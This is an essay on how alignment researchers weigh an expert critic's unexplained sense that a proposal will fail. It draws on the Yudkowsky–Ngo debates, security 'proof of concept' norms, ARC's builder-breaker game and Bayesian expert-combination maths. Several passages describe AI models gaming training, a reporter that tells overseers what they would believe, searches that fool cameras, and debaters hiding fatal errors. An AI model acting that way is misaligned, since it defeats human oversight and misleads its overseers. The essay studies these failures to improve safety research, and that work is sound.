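# How Much Weight Alignment Researchers Should Give to an Experienced Critic's Unexplained Sense That a Proposal Will Fail

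## Objections without a stated reason, and how alignment researchers have argued over them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. They propose methods for doing this and look for flaws in each other's proposals. A critic can usually identify the flaw, but occasionally an experienced critic is convinced that a method will fail and cannot say how. The researchers who proposed the method then have to decide how much weight to give that conviction.

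Suppose a team wants an AI system to answer questions truthfully even when nobody can check the answers. It plans to train the system on easier questions that people can already answer, and expects the truthfulness to carry over to the hard ones. A critic who has been reading such plans for fifteen years says that this one will fail. She does not know which step will break. The plan reminds her of others that went wrong, but she cannot say what they have in common. The team can build the system anyway or spend a month looking for a flaw that may not exist.

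An alignment proposal is a training method or other procedure, together with a claim that it will keep an AI system's behaviour within what its developers intend. A critic is anyone who judges whether that claim holds. Some critics are red-teamers, whose job is to look for ways a system or plan can fail or be broken. A tacit judgment rests on cues that the person making it cannot fully report, as when a chess player dislikes a position before calculating anything. An unexplained objection is a critic's judgment that a proposal will fail, given without naming a specific way it would fail.

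A critic can talk about an objection at length and still leave it unexplained if they give no specific reason the proposal would fail. "Clever systems find loopholes" is a reason of sorts, but it applies to every proposal and doesn't identify a step the team could repair.

### Critics who cannot say, and critics who will not

A team that hears no reason should first find out why the critic gave none. Some critics have a reason but keep it to themselves because they have promised confidentiality or think sharing it would be dangerous. Software developers routinely withhold information in this way. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has held back details of suspected security holes until a repair was ready. In alignment, the fear is that explaining why a method fails might also help somebody build more powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research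 Institute and one of the field's earliest writers, discussed this problem in a published 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He said that sharing a theory about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, does the world a disservice if the theory is true, and that an argument built on the theory is unsound if it is false.

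A critic who is withholding a reason could tell it in confidence to someone both sides trust, and that person could report whether it holds up. This doesn't work when the critic can't put their reason into words.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on how to criticise safety plans, notes that a minor technical objection is usually good news for the team, since it suggests that the critic finds the plan plausible in outline and wants the details firmed up. But a critic who has a strong, vague sense that the whole plan is hopeless may also, when pressed, find only minor problems. The objection looks the same in writing in both cases. A team that fixes the problem and considers the matter closed may therefore have answered an objection its critic never cared much about. It can find this out only by asking how she would feel about the plan if the problem were gone.

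### Why the team cannot simply try it

In most engineering, a test would settle an argument like this, but the plan in the opening case shows why alignment is harder. The plan concerns answers that people cannot check, and the team can score the system only on answers that they can check. The system may do perfectly on those whether or not the critic is right.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried that a method that works for AI of about human ability could stop working soon after AI passes that level. Any method that relies on the AI being unable to outwit people has this weakness. Clear warnings might come only when the danger is close, leaving too little time to invent another method.

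Researchers still worry that alignment methods will fail, even as those methods have improved. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 per cent. One possible cause is training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training because it has worked out what the training rewards. If very capable models do this regardless of how developers set up the details, every approach that tries to shape what models learn will fail at once, including those with good results today. Teams can and should run experiments on current models, but the experiments leave part of the question to judgment, and an unexplained objection can influence that judgment.

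### Yudkowsky and the perpetual motion machine

A physicist can reject drawings of a perpetual motion machine without finding the specific flaw, because the machine would have to produce energy from nothing, which is impossible. If the inventor adds a flywheel, the physicist can reject the new drawings for the same reason. Yudkowsky thinks that a good enough understanding of intelligence lets a critic dismiss whole classes of alignment proposals in the same way.

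Yudkowsky's argument concerns consequentialism, by which he means steering towards outcomes. A consequentialist system predicts the results of its possible actions, weights them by how strongly it prefers them and how likely they are, and spends its resources accordingly. Expected utility theory formalizes this idea. Yudkowsky expects any AI that can solve enough new problems to work roughly this way, whatever its builders intended. Many proposals are for a system that does difficult, useful work but lacks some dangerous trait. If the same steering produces both the work and the trait, adjusting the details won't separate them, and a critic who sees this can reject the proposal before reading to the end.

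Yudkowsky's remarks in an earlier conversation of the same series, which he and Ngo also published, suggest that a critic's knowledge resembles a skill that takes practice to acquire, so writing the argument down for others to check may not be enough. He said that Ngo would have to do homework exercises to hold the concept as he held it, and that he did not know how to prescribe them. His one guess was to take an agent whose choices supposedly break the rules of expected utility and work out how to drain money from it. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo might grasp the idea after doing this a few dozen times with harder cases.

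Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, reread Yudkowsky's older essays to work out what he meant, and stated the position more carefully than Yudkowsky had in the conversations. On Shimi's reading, deep knowledge is an understanding of the causes behind a pattern, compact enough that one could rederive many known facts from it, while shallow knowledge covers only the pattern. For example, Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, held for decades, but the trend was the work of human engineers. Someone who knows this will hesitate to extend it to a time when machines do the engineering.

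Knowing the causes at work seldom lets someone forecast exactly what will happen. It is much more useful for ruling outcomes out, because several causal accounts can differ on nearly every detail and still all rule out the same outcome. This is the best argument anyone has made for the critic in the opening case. She could have good reason to expect the proposal to fail without being able to say where, and then her failure to identify the faulty step does not count against her.

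The comparison with physics makes the critic's position look stronger than it is, though. A physicist who can't say which wheel of a perpetual motion machine will fail can still name the law the machine violates, and the inventor can look it up. The critic has no such law to cite. Yudkowsky did not claim that his own case was as strong as thermodynamics. He told Ngo that if it were, they would not be having the debate. Since it isn't, he says how things look to him and watches for what he calls a miracle.

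A sound law may also not apply to the case at hand in the way a critic thinks. An examiner who saw a windmill turn all day without fuel might mistake it for a perpetual motion machine, even though he understood conservation of energy correctly. Yudkowsky described a similar mistake of his own. In 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson over how AI would become powerful, and concentrated on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems redesign themselves. Deep learning then produced powerful systems by a more mundane route that relied heavily on more computing power. Yudkowsky maintains that his old argument was correct about its subject, but that a different subject proved to be the one that mattered. Ngo answered that the argument had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would come along and make the abstraction less relevant, and that this assumption made it wrong. Yudkowsky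 accepted the point, and had already allowed that he could be mistaken about other things in similar ways. So even a team that trusts a critic's general understanding has to ask why she thinks it applies to this proposal.

### Ngo's request for predictions

Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky replied that it rarely makes successful predictions that would impress a doubter, because its predictions match what people already know from common sense. For example, people want some things more than others, and if a regulation blocks one way of making money, they look for another. Ngo agreed that most predictions of a deep theory will already be known, but he said the theory of evolution has also produced plenty of new ones, and that expected utility theory should have done the same if it were as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. He worried that people find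 a theory that fits the facts they have already collected, then overestimate how strongly those facts support it. He considered advance predictions approximately the only reliable protection against this error.

Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, that both are already familiar, and that people who refuse to reason from them will end up using some unstated theory instead. He also pointed to political superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments, who predict murky events well, often without having spelled out a theory.

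The first answer is fair, but the second helps Ngo more than Yudkowsky. Superforecasters are worth hearing without a full explanation, but people listen to them because their forecasts have been scored. When Ngo asked in the later conversation whether Yudkowsky had made advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, Yudkowsky said none came especially to mind. He told Ngo that his view of the future does not entitle him to know such things except in rare flashes. Yet when discussing the language model GPT-3 in the same exchange, he gave some credit to the outlook of Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky evidently regards successful predictions as evidence, as did Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who later reviewed Yudkowsky's own record.

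Readers of the conversations were divided. One complained that the argument amounted to "trust me". If Einstein had announced his conclusions in 1906 and added that nobody could follow them without homework he was unable to specify, other physicists could have moved towards his view only as far as they trusted his reputation. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that anyone who doubts that a deep theory applies to AI should identify how AI differs and show that the difference matters, instead of asking for a track record. But this is an odd burden of proof, because sceptics would have to refute every sweeping theory on offer, and people have tied the future of AI to capitalism and to symbolic logic with equal confidence.

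Shimi sympathised with the complaint but thought it went too far. Yudkowsky's older essays contained the explanations, so a reader could check the claim with a lot of work, and choosing not to do that work doesn't make the claim uncheckable. Shimi also wanted more from Yudkowsky, and argued that if a mental model lets a critic see at a glance that proposals will fail, others should try to extract and stress-test it. His example comes from computer science, where researchers working on the P versus NP problem proved "barriers", results showing that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle the question. A barrier serves the same purpose as the physicist's law, because anyone with a new proof idea can check whether it runs into one without relying on an expert's intuition.

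Even Einstein, Yudkowsky's favourite example of a thinker who could tell in advance what a correct theory would look like, relied partly on observation. While working out general relativity, he spent over a year on a mistaken approach, which he abandoned partly because his calculations did not match the orbit of Mercury. His sense of what a law of physics should look like narrowed the possibilities enormously, but it was not enough by itself to identify the right theory.

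### The security norm of showing the flaw

Professional hackers and those who defend against them have a harsher rule for critics, which the forum writer lc recommended to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "POC" stands for proof of concept, a working demonstration that a claimed flaw is real, and "GTFO" means that anyone without one should leave. A hacker who claims that a product has a security hole earns no standing, however persuasive the argument, until the attack works, ideally on the product itself but at least on a toy program.

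lc gives four reasons for such strictness. The most important for present purposes concerns memory. If someone warns of a disaster and it happens, people remember the warning, and if nothing happens they forget it within a few years. Someone who correctly says that a danger is minor gets no credit at all, because afterwards it seems obvious. The cheapest way to look wise is therefore to list everything that could go wrong. A critic who objects to every proposal will have foreseen every failure, which is why probability theory compares how often a critic objects to flawed proposals with how often she objects to sound ones.

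Security researchers also have a financial incentive to make frightening predictions, which raise their importance and their salaries. lc does not accuse alignment researchers of this and calls those lc has met extraordinarily sincere. Self-selection is harder to avoid. People enter the security business because they already believe computer security is a large problem they can help solve, and they are ready to hear that things are bad.

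The last reason is technical. Unskilled attackers are poor at anticipating defenders. They can easily write down an attack that convinces an ordinary software engineer, and newcomers are often shocked at how many of their attacks almost work but fail on small, specific details that a defender had thought about. lc borrows a term from chess, where players who cannot analyse a complicated position begin "seeing ghosts", meaning counterattacks that are not on the board. Seeing ghosts presumably feels a lot like expertise to the person doing it. A demonstration distinguishes the two and also shows defenders what kind of flaw they are dealing with. A critic who is right that a flaw exists but wrong about what it is may lead them to build the wrong defence.

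lc anticipates the obvious reply. Failing to find an exploit does not show that there is none, and a company has to withstand its real attackers, who may be better than the critic in the room. The norm is a rule for handing out credit. A team deciding whether to go ahead with a proposal has a different problem, and can decline to praise a critic while still taking precautions.

The discussion that followed drew a more helpful distinction between claiming that a program has a particular flaw and claiming that it has some flaw. Most claims of a particular flaw are false, so it is reasonable to demand a demonstration. But when a developer has just announced near certainty that the program has no flaws, the developer is the one making the extraordinary claim. The critic can answer it by pointing to the monthly repairs that the richest software companies issue for their best products, and doesn't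 need a proof of concept for one particular hole. How much weight an unexplained objection deserves thus depends partly on what the team has claimed. Very little may be needed to cast doubt on "this will certainly work". If the team claims only that "this is worth a six-month trial", a general suspicion that something is wrong adds almost nothing to what the team already assumed.

Sceptics answered that alignment has no comparable history of failures. Mozilla's developers can justify treating certain crashes as security holes before anyone has exploited them, because hackers have turned tens of thousands of similar crashes into working attacks. Their suspicion is based on a known class of cases, while alignment researchers do not yet agree on what the classes are in their own field.

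However, waiting for a demonstration can be foolish. Cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. They had a mathematical argument that larger machines would do worse damage, and nobody required them to show a real attack first. A later reviewer of lc's essay did not want to see a proof of concept for a misaligned superintelligence, but thought the alignment field had improved as it came to rely more on experiments and demonstrations. The reviewer proposed a softer version of the slogan: show the flaw, or admit that you are unsure. This would let the critic in the opening case speak, as long as she claims no more certainty than she can support.

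### The builder and the breaker

Under the Alignment Research Center's method, a critic needs more than a feeling that a proposal will fail, but doesn't have to demonstrate the failure. Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce a bad result. The builder may then argue that the situation is implausible, ask for more detail and look for inconsistencies. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

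The report's main example is the plan from the opening case. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery, and the builder wants to train a "reporter", a part of the system that says what is actually happening in the vault. The builder first proposes training it on situations that people fully understand. The breaker replies that this could produce either of two reporters. One translates what the AI knows into human terms, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. Both give identical answers in training, because people supplied the answers and understood every situation. (Where people made mistakes, the second reporter even scores better, since it copies them.) Their answers differ when a thief swaps the diamond for a fake in a way no human viewer would notice, because the second reporter still says the diamond is safe.

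The critic had not offered a story like this, which the team can examine and try to repair. The story is not a demonstration, because nobody has built the vault and the breaker does not claim that training would produce the bad reporter. The builder next proposes letting one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, so that the training answers come from somebody who knows the trick. The breaker answers that a reporter could imitate a very thorough human observer, who checks for every trick a human operator might use, and still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

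The players may leave things vague only if they could make them precise when asked. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal but expects to be able to formalise it. If the players struggle to make a counterexample precise, that is a sign that they have gone further than their intuitions can support.

Christiano has given an example from his own work of testing a hunch by turning it into a specific story. In his story, an AI learns to model the world atom by atom and therefore has no use for human concepts such as "diamond". He withdrew it because it was impossible: the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then tried a version in which the AI models the world in terms that are merely stranger or lower-level than human ones, and the problem came back. His first stated reason was wrong, but he judged the worry behind it to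 be sound. A team that stopped after refuting the first version would have wrongly dismissed that worry.

The centre's technical agenda has developed a good deal since the 2021 report, as the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains, but others now use the builder-breaker game. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recasts it as cooperation between two people who guard against different errors, and drops the original requirement that a strategy survive every conceivable case. A builder may argue that a plan will probably work, as long as the assumptions that make the counterexamples unlikely are stated. The essay also suggests that a critic with a vague sense of doom can keep refuting specific versions of the plan by finding technical faults in each. The faults are worth finding even if her feeling is wrong, and if it is right, the team still makes slow progress.

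One commenter thought that the builder-breaker game leads researchers astray. Each time the breaker describes a speculative danger, the builder designs around it, and after several rounds they are considering only a few convoluted designs, having abandoned simple methods that might have worked. His example was an AI that trainers reward for approaching diamonds. He argued that whether it comes to care about diamonds or about the reward process depends on how training shapes the network, and that researchers can run experiments to narrow this down. The breaker's story shows only that the bad result is conceivable, but researchers then treat it as a finding. The reply was that the builder is free to make this argument, so the fault lies with players who concede too early. The rules do allow this, but they favour the breaker, who needs only one plausible story, and a respected critic will find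 it easier than most to have her stories accepted.

### Whether training has an adversary

Yudkowsky has long urged alignment researchers to adopt what he calls the security mindset, which means recognizing that a system's safety rests on a story about why it is safe, and continuing to remove assumptions from that story. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objects that training a model is unlike defending against an adversary, so instincts that work well in security may not transfer.

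In security, a single hole can be fatal because intelligent people are searching for it and will exploit it. A red-teamer with years of experience in security learns to feel alarm at any gap. Ordinary training has no such opponent, since the procedure adjusts a network in small steps towards better scores on its examples. Many imperfect methods work well under those conditions. If this is right, an expert's unexplained alarm could be genuine, and well founded in security, but still give the team little evidence about a training method.

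The vault example suggests how the security-minded could answer. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and picks the ones whose results look good on camera. Some of those sequences look good because they fool the camera. The search will tend to find them if they score well, so a strong enough search can exploit the same weaknesses an attacker would, even without malice.

The disagreement is therefore about how hard a method searches, and for what. A proposal that has an AI look for plans people will approve of is close to the security case, while one that trains a model to imitate human writing is much further away, at least until the model can scheme on its own account. Teams can sometimes investigate this directly, and they can ask a critic with a security background who or what in the proposal is looking for the hole. Psychologists give another reason to ask, which is that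 intuition tends to become accurate only where people learn promptly whether they were right. Security practitioners get a fair amount of such feedback, but lc thinks even they give vague warnings too much credit.

### An unexplained doubt on the other side

In all these disputes the person with the hunch is the pessimist, but a hunch can also count against pessimism. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) tried to explain why he felt uneasy about very high estimates of the risk from AI, such as an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He considers the danger real, and put his own figure at around 10 per cent. He could not refute the arguments for the higher numbers one by one, but he wanted to give some weight to the feeling itself, and warned that putting it into words might only produce rationalisations.

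He did find partial reasons. A long chain of argument that uses slightly inaccurate concepts can go wrong at a step nobody notices. His example is the land value tax, which on paper has no harmful side effects and has persuaded many clever people, until someone asks how officials would measure the value of the land. He also suspects a selection effect. A small and able community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, but no community has put the same effort into the opposite case, because people who find the idea absurd work on other things. A newcomer will therefore find many more arguments for danger, whichever side is right. It can also take time to see what is wrong with a bad argument. In a discussion that Sempere quotes, a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, recalls needing a while to understand Aquinas's proofs of God's existence and why they fail.

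One commenter, who thinks the risk is very high, was not persuaded by Sempere's worries, arguing that the debate is old, people have searched for arguments in both directions, and an undiscovered consideration matters less when they are on their thousandth argument than on their tenth. Another commenter defers to the people with high estimates, but "at a discount" for worries like Sempere's, and ends up near 5 per cent. But she noted that if everyone discounts the experts, the experts have a reason to exaggerate.

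Sempere's doubt has the same form as the objection in the opening case, but it is about an argument for catastrophe instead of a training method. A researcher who gives weight to the veteran's unexplained sense that a plan will fail has no principled ground for ignoring Sempere's unexplained sense that the case for doom is too neat, unless the two people differ in their track records or in how they came by the feeling. Sempere worried that other people's arguments could no longer change his mind, but he thought he could still be swayed by making predictions about AI progress and seeing which way of thinking does better.

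## What probability theory says about an opinion given without reasons

A team that cannot examine a critic's reasons can still treat her objection as data, much as a doctor uses a blood test without knowing the chemistry behind it. The weight of the objection depends on how often she objects to proposals that fail and how often she objects to proposals that work, not on what she was thinking.

### Turning an objection into a probability

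The calculation starts from the base rate, which is the share of comparable proposals that fail, before the team considers anyone's opinion. The critic's hit rate is the share of flawed proposals to which she objects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals to which she objects. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

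odds of failure after the objection = odds of failure before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of failure are the chance that the proposal fails divided by the chance that it doesn't.

Suppose that 30 per cent of proposals like the team's fail, and that the critic in the opening case objects to 70 per cent of flawed proposals and 20 per cent of sound ones. Her likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The odds of failure start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and her objection multiplies them by 3.5 to give 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent. (These figures are only illustrative, though medical researchers have measured such rates for doctors' hunches.)

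Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 proposals:

| | Critic objects | Critic stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Sound | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 35 proposals she objects to, 21 (60 per cent) are flawed. Only 9 of the 65 she lets pass are flawed, so if she reads the plan and raises no objection, the chance of failure falls to about 14 per cent. This holds only if she would have voiced any doubts. If she only skimmed the first page, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

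A critic who objects to every proposal has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, so her likelihood ratio is also 1. Her objections are therefore no evidence that a particular proposal will fail, however often proposals fail.

The base rate matters as much as how good the critic is. With the same ratio of 3.5, an objection raises a 5 per cent chance of failure to 16 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance to 97 per cent. Two people who agree about how good the critic is can therefore disagree about the proposal if they start from different base rates.

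Choosing a base rate is awkward even with good statistics. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) describes an insurance broker who wants to know how likely a 42-year-old travelling salesman is to have a motor accident next year. The broker's tables give 11 per cent for 42-year-olds and 18 per cent for travelling salesmen, but nothing for people who are both. The plan in the opening case also belongs to two groups, methods that train on easy questions and methods for overseeing an AI that knows more than its overseers, but nobody has counted the failures in either group.

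### Experts as a source of data

Statisticians and decision theorists worked out this way of using experts in the 1970s. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented what Morris called the first theory of expert use wholly consistent with the Bayesian view that a probability measures someone's degree of belief. In his framework, a decision maker first describes what they know about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the expert's opinion with their own. Morris also considered how much an expert's opinion is worth paying for.

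Lindley, Tversky and Brown's *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978) sets out an "external approach", which treats the expert only as a provider of data. Someone who hears a weather forecast has to ask what this forecaster would tend to announce if it were going to rain tomorrow, and what she would tend to announce if it weren't. Most people find these questions unfamiliar because they are used to asking how likely rain is given the forecast, not how likely the forecast is given rain. The answers correspond to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and Lindley and his co-authors relate them to false positives and false negatives in medicine.

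An expert may be better at recognising when a problem is present than when it is absent. Lindley and colleagues suggest, for example, that a physician may find it easier to recognise appendicitis than to recognise that abdominal pain has another cause. Similarly, a critic might object to almost every flawed proposal but also to many sound ones. Her objection would then be only weak evidence that a proposal is flawed, while her silence would be strong evidence that it is sound.

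The listener can also end up more confident than the expert. In one of their numerical examples, the listener should assign a probability of 75 per cent when the expert says 67, and 92 per cent when the expert says 82. This expert is good at telling the two situations apart but gives probabilities that are too cautious. Other experts are too bold, and the listener should move their probabilities towards the base rate. How certain the critic sounds is therefore a poor guide until the team knows how often she has been right when she sounded that certain.

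Dawid and colleagues note that ideally each expert would report all the data and background knowledge behind an opinion, so that the decision maker could combine everything directly. They say this almost never happens because there is too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts often can't identify the basis of their intuitive opinions. The decision maker then has only the opinions to work with.

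Dawid and his co-authors show that a decision maker should adopt an expert's probability if the two started with the same beliefs and only the expert has since learned anything. These conditions seldom hold in alignment. The team usually knows things about its own plan that the critic doesn't, and Yudkowsky and Ngo, for example, start from different pictures of intelligence. A decision maker who has private information should treat themselves as a second expert and combine the two opinions.

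Using the likelihood ratio requires less agreement. A team can think a critic's whole outlook is mistaken and still learn from her objections if she objects more often to flawed proposals than to sound ones. It could even learn from a critic who objects more often to sound proposals, since her likelihood ratio would be below 1 and her objection would count as evidence in a proposal's favor.

*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) contrasts the Bayesian tradition with a game-theoretic one, which treats the expert as a better-informed player in a game with the person seeking advice. A critic whose reputation suffers more from a missed disaster than from a needless warning has a reason to object when in doubt. The team should expect a higher false-alarm rate from her, whether or not she does this consciously.

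### A critic who may have no special insight

The calculation so far assumes that the team knows the critic's rates, but in practice it will be unsure whether her feeling tracks anything at all. Suppose she is equally likely to be as good as described above or to be uninformative, objecting to half of all proposals, sound or unsound. Her hit rate, averaged over the two possibilities, is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6, and her false-alarm rate is (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35. The ratio of the two falls to about 1.7, and her objection raises the chance of failure from 30 per cent to only 42 per cent.

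This is a little less than 45 per cent, the midpoint between 30 and 60, because the objection is also evidence about the critic. An informative critic objects to 35 proposals in 100 and an uninformative one to 50, so hearing an objection lowers the chance that she is informative from 50 per cent to 41. A team that averaged the two likelihood ratios, 3.5 and 1, would get 2.25 and put the chance of failure at 49 per cent, which is too high.

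Doubt about the critic also makes her silence less reassuring. If she lets a plan pass, its chance of failure is now about 21 per cent instead of 14. A record of her past judgments would help show which kind of critic she is, but it has to include the proposals she let pass.

### Several critics who agree

If a second critic with the same rates also objects, and she relies on independent cues, the team can multiply the odds by 3.5 again. This raises them from 1.5 to 5.25, and the chance of failure from 60 per cent to 84. The critics are independent in this sense if, among flawed proposals, knowing that one objected doesn't help to predict whether the other did, and the same is true among sound ones. Two good critics can meet this condition and still agree fairly often, because both are responding to the same flaws.

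A second critic who echoes the first adds no information, so the chance of failure stays at 60 per cent. Most real cases lie between pure echo and independent judgement. If the second critic repeats the first critic's verdict half the time and judges for herself the other half, her agreement raises the chance of failure only to 68 per cent. Her disagreement is more informative, because if she stays silent after the first critic has objected, she must have judged for herself. Her silence therefore counts as much as a fully independent critic's and lowers the chance of failure to 36 per cent.

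Alignment critics can agree with each other for many reasons other than being right. The decision analyst Simon French writes in *Introduction to Expert Judgement* that experts' judgments are correlated because they share a scientific base and have similar education and experiences. He adds that their judgments are also correlated with the decision maker's. People who learned to think about AI from the same few essays may miss the same problems and raise the same false alarms.

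Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that what each further source adds can shrink very rapidly. For example, if people estimate a quantity with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.5, ten people provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them provides more than two independent people would. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, regarded this dependence as the main difficulty in pooling expert opinion, and recommended training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent.

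A team can also mislead itself by asking many critics and remembering only the objections. Suppose it shows its plan to ten independent critics, each with the rates above. The chance that at least one objects is 89 per cent if the plan is sound and nearly 100 per cent if it is flawed. Learning only that "someone experienced thinks this will fail" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and raises the team's probability that the plan is flawed from 30 per cent to 32. The team would learn far more from the number who objected.

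### What remains of a feeling once its reasons are known

When a critic can give some of her reasons, the team can examine them directly and rely less on her authority. Yudkowsky (2007) explained why in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, with the example of a lawn sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and the sidewalk has a 90 per cent chance of being slippery while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they also know that it is night. Night matters only because it makes the sprinkler more likely to be on. In probability theory, knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens off" the night.

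Yudkowsky sees a similar chain between truth and expert opinion. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and the arguments persuade the experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. But once a listener has the arguments, the belief has nothing more to tell them:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

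The screening is complete only if the listener can follow the argument and the speaker has stated everything that persuaded them. One commenter replied that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually still give too much credence to authority. His essay allows two other exceptions. A good authority is more likely to know of any counter-evidence, which the listener can't discover by hearing only the evidence in favour. Judging the strength of a step in an argument may also take intuitions that the listener could acquire only through the authority's thirty years of experience. The homework exercises he later told Ngo to do seem to be a response to this second exception.

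An unexplained objection is the extreme case, in which the team has the expert's belief but no argument. With no argument to screen it off, the belief keeps its full weight as evidence. Once reasons are available, the belief counts only for what it adds to prediction after the team has taken all the stated reasons into account.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 35 proposals in 100 rely on truthfulness carrying over from easy questions to hard ones, that 21 of these are flawed, and that the critic objects to exactly those 35. Her hit rate is still 0.7 and her false-alarm rate 0.2. But a team that knows its plan has this feature, and knows how often such plans fail, should already put the chance of failure at 60 per cent. If it moves to 84 per cent after hearing her objection, it has counted the same evidence twice. To find the incremental value, the team would have to check whether,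 among those 35, she objects more often to the flawed plans than to the sound ones. In this example she objects to all of them, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 60 per cent. If she were twice as likely to object to the flawed ones, her objection would raise it to 75 per cent.

The same reasoning applies when the team refutes a critic's stated reason and she remains convinced, as Christiano did when his story about an AI that models the world atom by atom proved impossible. The refutation removes only the part of the objection that depended on that reason. The team needs to know how often she stays convinced after a refutation when the proposal is flawed, and how often she does when it is sound. The team can learn nothing from her persistence if she never gives up an objection.

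### Believing an objection and acting on it

A team cannot decide what to do from a 60 per cent chance of failure alone. Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction Between Inference and Decision*, separates inference, which ends with a probability, from decision, which also needs utilities. A utility is a number for how good an action would be if a given outcome occurred. The team should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

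Suppose the project will take 12 months, and the team can first spend 2.5 months looking for a flaw. If there is one, the search has a half chance of finding it, which would save the whole 12 months. At the base rate of 30 per cent, the search saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 12 = 1.8 months on average, less than the 2.5 months it takes. If the critic's objection raises the probability of a flaw to 60 per cent, the average saving is 3.6 months, and the search becomes worthwhile. A search that took only one month, as in the opening case, would be worth doing even at 30 per cent, so the objection would not change the decision.

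The search is worth doing once the chance of failure exceeds about 42 per cent. If the team thinks there is an even chance that the critic is uninformative, its estimate of the chance of failure is almost exactly that, so the decision is a toss-up. A second independent objection would raise the estimate to 84 per cent and make the search worth five months.

Whether to abandon the project, by contrast, depends on what success would be worth. If the chance of failure is 60 per cent, a team that searches first will stop after the search in 30 per cent of cases and go on to spend the 12 months in the other 70. On average it will spend 2.5 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.9 months, for a 40 per cent chance of success. The project is therefore worth pursuing if success would be worth more than about 27 months of the team's work. For many research projects with a 60 per cent chance of failure, success would be worth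 much more than that.

If the search finds nothing, the chance of failure drops from 60 to 43 per cent. It doesn't go back to 30, because the search misses half of all flaws. The team can then start work without having shown that the critic was wrong.

These calculations assume that a flawed method would only waste the team's time. If the team might use the method without noticing the flaw, it also has to count the harm that would follow, and a much smaller probability of a flaw can then justify searching for one or refusing to deploy the method. Even this risk is no reason to abandon the research, as long as the team can study the method without relying on it.

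A team also shouldn't take its own figures too seriously. French (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, endorses most of Lindley's position after fifty years of applying it, but denies that probabilities can capture every uncertainty. Someone has to judge whether the model fits the world, and French thinks no number can express that judgment. Few alignment proposals have had a clear outcome, so a critic's false-alarm rate may be largely a judgment of this kind. The calculation can still help by showing which figures the decision depends on.

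### Knowing that a flaw exists without finding it

Researchers working on AI debate have faced a more severe version of the critic's problem. Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges who won. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters narrow their disagreement step by step. For example, one AI might write a large change to a program, and the other might claim that a function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, they are disagreeing about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up.

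In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested this idea by having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

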